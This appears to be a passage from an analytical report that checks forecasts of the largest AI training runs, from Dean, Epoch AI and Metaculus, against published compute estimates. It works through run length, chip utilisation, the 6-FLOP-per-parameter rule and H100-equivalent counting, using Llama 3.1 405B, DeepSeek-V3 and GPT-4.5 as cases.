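The test stops in 2025 because no published compute estimate covers the leading models of 2026. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest run of known size. OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 Astra by November 2026, but without a compute estimate nobody can check Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would be a larger run than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's estimates for older models also vary in quality. In its list of models above 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI notes that several developers published too little for a direct estimate. A run with a missing or rough figure may still have been large, so the error ratios for February 2026 are upper limits. If a company had completed an undisclosed run of 2e27 FLOP by then, Dean's ratio would fall from 8 to 2.

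Commentators have guessed, without disclosed figures, that the largest models of 2026 took about 1e27 FLOP to train. They based this partly on the size of model that current chips can serve. Even if they are right, the run that Dean expected by May 2025 came about a year late, and his forecast of 4e27 FLOP for February 2026 was several times too high.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters whether anyone will train a model with at least 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. It plans to settle the question mainly from Epoch AI's list and will count only models published before the deadline. A developer could therefore pass 1e27 FLOP and leave the question unresolved by publishing nothing. Dean's forecast is that the leading company will have completed a run of 2e28 FLOP by June 2027, 20 times RAND's threshold.

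### Would extending the trend have done better?

A forecaster who ignored chips could have started from GPT-4, which used about 2e25 FLOP, and assumed that the computing power used in the largest run would keep growing by a factor of four to five each year. Epoch AI estimates that this growth has been fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. Its August 2024 study estimated fourfold growth a year and put the largest run at that time at about 5e25 FLOP.

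The table compares these extrapolations with Dean's forecast. The first two start from GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the third from August 2024. The last row gives the largest published estimate for a model released by each date. The figure for Grok 3, 3e26, is the middle of its estimated range.

| Method | By May 2025 | By February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's forecast from chip supply | 1e27 | 4e27 |
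| Fivefold growth from GPT-4 | 7e26 | 2.3e27 |
| Fourfold growth from GPT-4 | 4e26 | 1.2e27 |
| Fourfold growth from 5e25 in August 2024 | 1.5e26 | 4e26 |
| Largest published estimate | 3e26 | 5e26 |

Extrapolating fourfold growth from GPT-4 gives an error ratio of 1.4 for May 2025 and 2.4 for February 2026, compared with 3 and 8 for Dean's forecast. Extrapolation did better because the past growth of training runs already reflects the share of computing power that companies chose to put into one run. Dean had to assume that share, and his assumption was too high. Neither method accounted for the pause after early 2025, so both have larger errors at the later date.

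The last extrapolation looks the most accurate for February 2026, with a ratio of 0.8, but only because two errors happened to roughly cancel out. When Epoch AI put the largest run at 5e25 FLOP, OpenAI was already three months into a run about four times that size, so the starting point was too low. The growth rate later proved too high by a similar factor.

A forecaster in early 2025 would not have known which starting point or growth rate to use. The choices in the table change the forecast for February 2026 almost sixfold, a narrower range than the factor of 30 that Epoch AI's chip-based method allowed for 2024.

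Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used the trend to forecast the number of large models, with growth of 4.6 times a year in its median scenario. Epoch AI tested the approach on earlier data and found that it worked fairly well up to five years ahead. It projected about 10 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027. Grok 3 was the first model above that threshold in its data.

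As a check, they added up the electricity that all these training runs would need. The total for 2026 was about 1 gigawatt, while the world's AI data centres already had an estimated 11 gigawatts of capacity in 2024. They also found that the runs together needed about five times as much computation as the largest one. On these figures, the largest run would use at most about 2% of the world's AI capacity. This is close to the 2.4% that Dean's assumptions imply for his first run and far below the 26% used in Epoch AI's ceiling for 2024.

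### What did Metaculus forecasters expect?

Metaculus, a website that collects and scores users' predictions, has hosted questions about both the largest training cluster and the largest training run. Some of its pages are easy to misread because they show a forecast and a result without giving the year they apply to.

In Metaculus' *How large will the largest cluster used to train an AI model be*, the median forecast was 27,900 chips, 0.55 times the result of 50,900. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 23,700 to 33,600, so most users guessed too low. The page does not label the year, but a list accompanying another Metaculus question, Barnett's *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (2020), gives about 50,900 for 2023, 200,000 for 2024 and more than 300,000 for 2025. The median forecast was therefore for 2023 and does not show how well users predicted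 Colossus or later sites.

The 2024 value of 200,000 matches the size xAI announced for Colossus, but some of those GPUs were probably not yet running at the end of that year, and Grok 3's training began on half as many. The 2025 value of 300,000 dates from November, before the year was over, so it may be only a forecast. It was also the top of the scale on the page that showed the 2023 result, so it could stand for any larger number.

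Metaculus measures the largest training run in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is 8.64e19 FLOP, the amount a machine running at 1e15 FLOP per second performs in a day. A copy of the Metaculus question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* shows a median forecast of 16,980 and a final result of 321,000. Taken at face value, the median forecast was too low by a factor of about 19.

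An earlier copy of the Metaculus question shows the same forecast, with the same quartiles, next to a result of 13,500 petaFLOPS-days. The question covers several dates, and the later copy probably pairs an old forecast with a newer result. With the earlier pairing, the error ratio is 1.3. But 13,500 petaFLOPS-days is 1.2e24 FLOP, about a seventeenth of GPT-4's training run, so the forecast was for a date before GPT-4.

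The result of 321,000 equals 2.8e25 FLOP, which falls between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. It probably describes the situation before Meta released the Llama model in July 2024, and the forecast that users made for that date is not shown beside it. A separate Metaculus question on the largest run in FLOP showed 5e26 in July 2025, again with no year attached. That matches Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, which xAI released the same month, so it could be either a result or a forecast that users had just updated.

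One Metaculus forecast for the largest run has not yet been resolved. Its median is 71.9 million petaFLOPS-days, or 6e27 FLOP, and the middle half runs from 6e26 to 9.5e28 FLOP. Metaculus closed the question to new predictions in March 2025 and scheduled it to resolve at the end of 2030, so the forecast is probably for the largest run by then. If so, the median user expected a run about a thirtieth the size of the 2e29 FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, and a quarter of the users expected one at most slightly larger than Grok 4's.

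## Were run length, utilisation and chip speed estimated correctly?

Run length, peak speed and utilisation are easier to check than company share or run share, because manufacturers publish peak speeds and a few developers have published enough to calculate run length and utilisation. For its 2024 ceiling, Epoch AI assumed six months of training, 8-bit speed and 40% utilisation. Dean assumed eight months and 16-bit speed for his first two runs, and his totals imply 20% and 29% utilisation.

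### Run length

In its projections to 2030, Epoch AI allowed for runs of two to nine months. It expected the longest runs only if progress in chips and training methods stalled, and otherwise thought they would probably stay under six months. Four models show how long runs have actually taken:

| Model | Released | Length of the run | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 90 to 100 days | Outside estimate |
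| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 78 days (72 to 89) | Developer's GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 54 days | Developer's GPU-hours |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 122 days (90 to 165) | Outside estimate |

The GPT-4 figure comes from Lee. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training on 2,048 H800s, or 54 days if every chip worked throughout. That is just below Epoch AI's range, and the other three runs are in its lower half. The 2024 ceiling was based on a six-month run, 2.3 times as long as Meta's and 1.5 times as long as GPT-4.5's.

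Runs are getting longer, though. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest when it came out, and found that training time grew by a factor of 1.4 a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). It expects this growth to stop, because a developer that starts a long run commits itself to the methods, and to some extent the chips, available at the time, while a developer that waits can start with better ones.

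To find the best run length, suppose that methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate of g per year, and that a run must end on a fixed date. A run of L years computes for L years, but by the end its methods and chips are L years old. Its value is therefore proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. Together these give a factor of 4.05 a year, so g is ln 4.05, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's estimate is also 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2.

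On the current trend, training runs would reach 8.6 months in May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, an earlier Epoch AI analysis, put the limit at one year and estimated that runs would reach it in March 2029. If run length grows 1.4-fold a year, it takes about 12 months to go from 8.6 months to a year, so the longer limit explains about 12 of the 22 months between the two dates. The rest comes from the earlier analysis's method, which compared the growth of runs with what the same hardware could have done in a year.

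Once runs stop getting longer, the computation in the largest run would grow about 3.4-fold a year instead of 4.8-fold, unless developers add chips faster. Epoch AI attributes about a third of past growth to longer runs, but a 1.4-fold yearly increase in run length accounts for closer to a fifth of 4.8-fold growth on a logarithmic scale. Developers can also spread a run over several clusters, as Epoch AI says they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. If so, the 63,000 H100s estimated for GPT-4.5's site may be only part of the hardware that trained it.

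Extending the trend back from May 2027 gives a run of about 4.4 months for a model finished in May 2025 and 5.7 months for one finished in February 2026. Dean allowed eight months for each, which is 1.8 and 1.4 times as long. These ratios are upper limits, because his periods include post-training. His third run lasts twelve months, from April 2026 to March 2027, which is longer than Epoch AI's estimate of the best length.

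The limit also affects forecasts for 2030. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a 5-gigawatt campus could support a 2e29 FLOP run, but only if it lasted more than 300 days. The same campus could complete about 7e28 FLOP in 100 days and about 1.8e29 FLOP in 8.6 months.

### Two ways to count a run's FLOP

Outsiders who know the hardware can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the peak speed per chip and an assumed utilisation. With the model's details instead, they can multiply its active parameters by the number of training tokens and then by 6.

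The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter that training takes for each token. The model first multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the model to find how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP more.

The training compute of a mixture-of-experts model depends on its active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. It was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3e24 FLOP. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6e25 FLOP, about three times what DeepSeek's chips could have done during the run at full 8-bit speed.

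The hardware count can't test utilisation, because it starts by assuming it. But where a developer publishes both the model and the hardware, dividing the token count by what the chips could have done at peak speed gives the utilisation. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. If it has the H100's peak speed, the calculation for DeepSeek-V3 is:

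| | At 16-bit peak speed | At 8-bit peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip (FLOP per second) | 9.9e14 | 2.0e15 |
| Possible in 2.664 million GPU-hours (FLOP) | 9.5e24 | 1.9e25 |
| Performed (FLOP) | 3.3e24 | 3.3e24 |
| Utilisation | 35% | 17% |

The chips did the same work in both columns. According to *How DeepSeek Did It*, DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for operations that include the model's linear transformations, which make up most of the arithmetic, and 16-bit or 32-bit numbers elsewhere. The 17% is therefore closer to the share of available speed that DeepSeek reached, while the 35% is comparable with Meta's figure. In *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3*, Baobao Algorithm Notes worked through the model's layers and calculated about 37%, close to the figure in the 16-bit column.

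Confusing the two columns produces large errors. One commenter on *artemium's Shortform*, a forum thread, estimated DeepSeek-V3's training compute from its hardware, using 2.8 million GPU-hours, an 8-bit speed of 1.4e15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation. Those inputs give 5.6e24 FLOP, 1.7 times the estimate based on token count. The 40% would have been a reasonable guess at 16-bit speed.

In 2024, Epoch AI also assumed 40% utilisation at 8-bit speed, or 8e14 FLOP per second for each H100. DeepSeek's chips and Meta's in the Llama 3 run both sustained 3.4e14, although Meta trained with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's assumption was therefore 2.3 times the actual speed in both cases.

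DeepSeek got no more FLOP per chip than Meta despite using 8-bit numbers, which is a little surprising. The two runs aren't directly comparable, because mixture-of-experts models send more data between chips and the H800's links are slower. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes memory, computational efficiency and the links between chips as the constraints that shaped the model's design. DeepSeek might have got even fewer FLOP per chip with 16-bit numbers.

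Training speed also less than doubled in a test on newer chips. PyTorch's *Enabling Up to 41% Faster Pre-Training* describes training DeepSeek-V3 on Nvidia's B200, whose peak speed is up to twice as high with 8-bit numbers. Switching to 8-bit numbers and speeding up communication between chips together made pre-training at most 41% faster.

### Is the 6 too low?

A 2025 audit of Aschenbrenner's forecasts argued that the factor of 6 is too low because it leaves out parameter updates, data exchange between chips and other overheads. The audit estimated that these multiply the computation by 2 to 6, which makes the true factor 12 to 36. Training Meta's Behemoth would then have taken 1e26 to 3e26 FLOP instead of 5.2e25.

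Llama 3.1 405B rules out most of that range. Meta's 30.84 million GPU-hours at full 16-bit speed come to 1.1e26 FLOP. Dividing by 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens gives a maximum of 17 FLOP per parameter per token, at 100% utilisation. A factor of 36 is therefore impossible, and a factor of 12 would need 69% utilisation, but Meta's team measured at most 43%.

Direct counts of the arithmetic also stay close to 6. *How DeepSeek Did It* gives the training FLOP per token for three models:

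| Model | Active parameters | FLOP per token | FLOP per parameter per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 2,448 billion | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 250 billion | 6.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 billion | 394 billion | 5.5 |

The overheads in the audit mostly add time rather than computation. Moving data between chips involves almost no arithmetic. Updating a parameter takes perhaps 10 to 20 FLOP, but this happens only once per training step, and each of Meta's steps covered about 16 million tokens. The update therefore adds far less than a millionth to the total computation.

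Utilisation already roughly accounts for an overhead of 2 to 6 times, since a run at 35% utilisation takes 2.9 times as long as it would at peak speed. Raising the 6 as well would count the same delay twice.

### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Peak speed is a convenient way to add up different chips, but it is often unclear which number format a quoted speed refers to. For Amazon's planned Trainium2 cluster, the choice of format alone changed the number of H100-equivalents by a factor of 2.

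Google's fifth-generation TPU came in two versions, one more efficient and one faster, and Epoch AI could only guess that the faster version made up between 10% and 90% of shipments. This is one reason Epoch AI's estimate of the company's stock of chips ranged from 400,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

Even a correct peak speed describes only arithmetic. Chips calculate much faster than memory can deliver numbers, so they have to use each number many times to stay busy. Epoch AI's 2024 study worked out how many tokens a GPU must process together for loading to take no longer than calculating:

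tokens = peak speed × bytes per number ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

Memory bandwidth is how much data the memory can deliver per second. For an H100 using 8-bit numbers, which take one byte each, the result is about 330 tokens. The H200 has the same peak speed but needs only about 210, because its memory delivers 4.8 trillion bytes per second. Both chips count as one H100-equivalent. The difference between them matters little in training, where developers process millions of tokens at a time, but it can matter a lot when a model answers individual users.

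Dean therefore used a separate unit for serving models, based on memory bandwidth. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 counts as 2.5 H100s by peak speed and 2.2 by bandwidth. The most extreme existing chip in his tables, made by Cerebras, counts as 5,800 H100s by bandwidth. But it has 44 gigabytes of memory, about half as much as an H100, so a single chip can hold only fairly small models.

Useful capacity has since grown faster than peak speed. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a listing of its research, capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity at 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. Agentic inference means running models that carry out long tasks in many steps, which requires keeping long histories in memory. Each unit of peak speed could therefore do 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Bandwidth probably doesn't fully explain this, since on Dean's figures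 it rose less than peak speed from the H100 to the B200. Larger memories and faster links between chips may have contributed.

The finding matters indirectly for a forecast of training runs. If demand for agentic work had grown only 2.6-fold, companies could have served it with 57% of the chips that the H100-equivalent count suggests they would need, and used the rest for training. Demand seems to have grown much faster than that. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicted a shortage, especially for long tasks. It estimated the world's capacity by assuming that chips serve a model called Kimi K2.6.

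### How large were the errors?

The table compares each assumption with the best available figure. Where it gives two error ratios, they are in the same order as the figures before them.

| Factor | Assumed | Realised | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run length (Epoch AI) | 6 months | 78 days (Llama 3.1 405B); 122 days (GPT-4.5) | 2.3; 1.5 |
| Run length (Dean) | 8 months | 4.4 months (trend, May 2025); 5.7 months (trend, February 2026) | 1.8; 1.4 |
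| Peak speed (Epoch AI) | 8-bit | 16-bit (Llama 3.1 405B); mostly 8-bit (DeepSeek-V3) | 2; 1 |
| Peak speed (Dean) | 16-bit | 16-bit (Llama 3.1 405B) | 1 |
| Utilisation (Epoch AI) | 40% | 35% (Llama 3.1 405B); 17% (DeepSeek-V3) | 1.1; 2.3 |
| Utilisation (Dean) | 20%; 29% | 35% | 0.6; 0.8 |

Epoch AI's errors are all in the same direction. Measured against Llama 3.1 405B, they multiply to about 5.4, not far short of 8, although Epoch AI was calculating an upper limit and had reason to make generous assumptions.

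Dean's errors in run length and utilisation nearly cancel. His forecast for February 2026 was 8 times the largest published estimate. Compared with that run, his run length was 1.4 times too long and his utilisation was 0.8 times the realised value, an overall ratio of about 1.2. Comparing his eight months with GPT-4.5's four instead raises the ratio to 1.7. Either way, other parts of the forecast must account for the remaining factor of 5 to 7.
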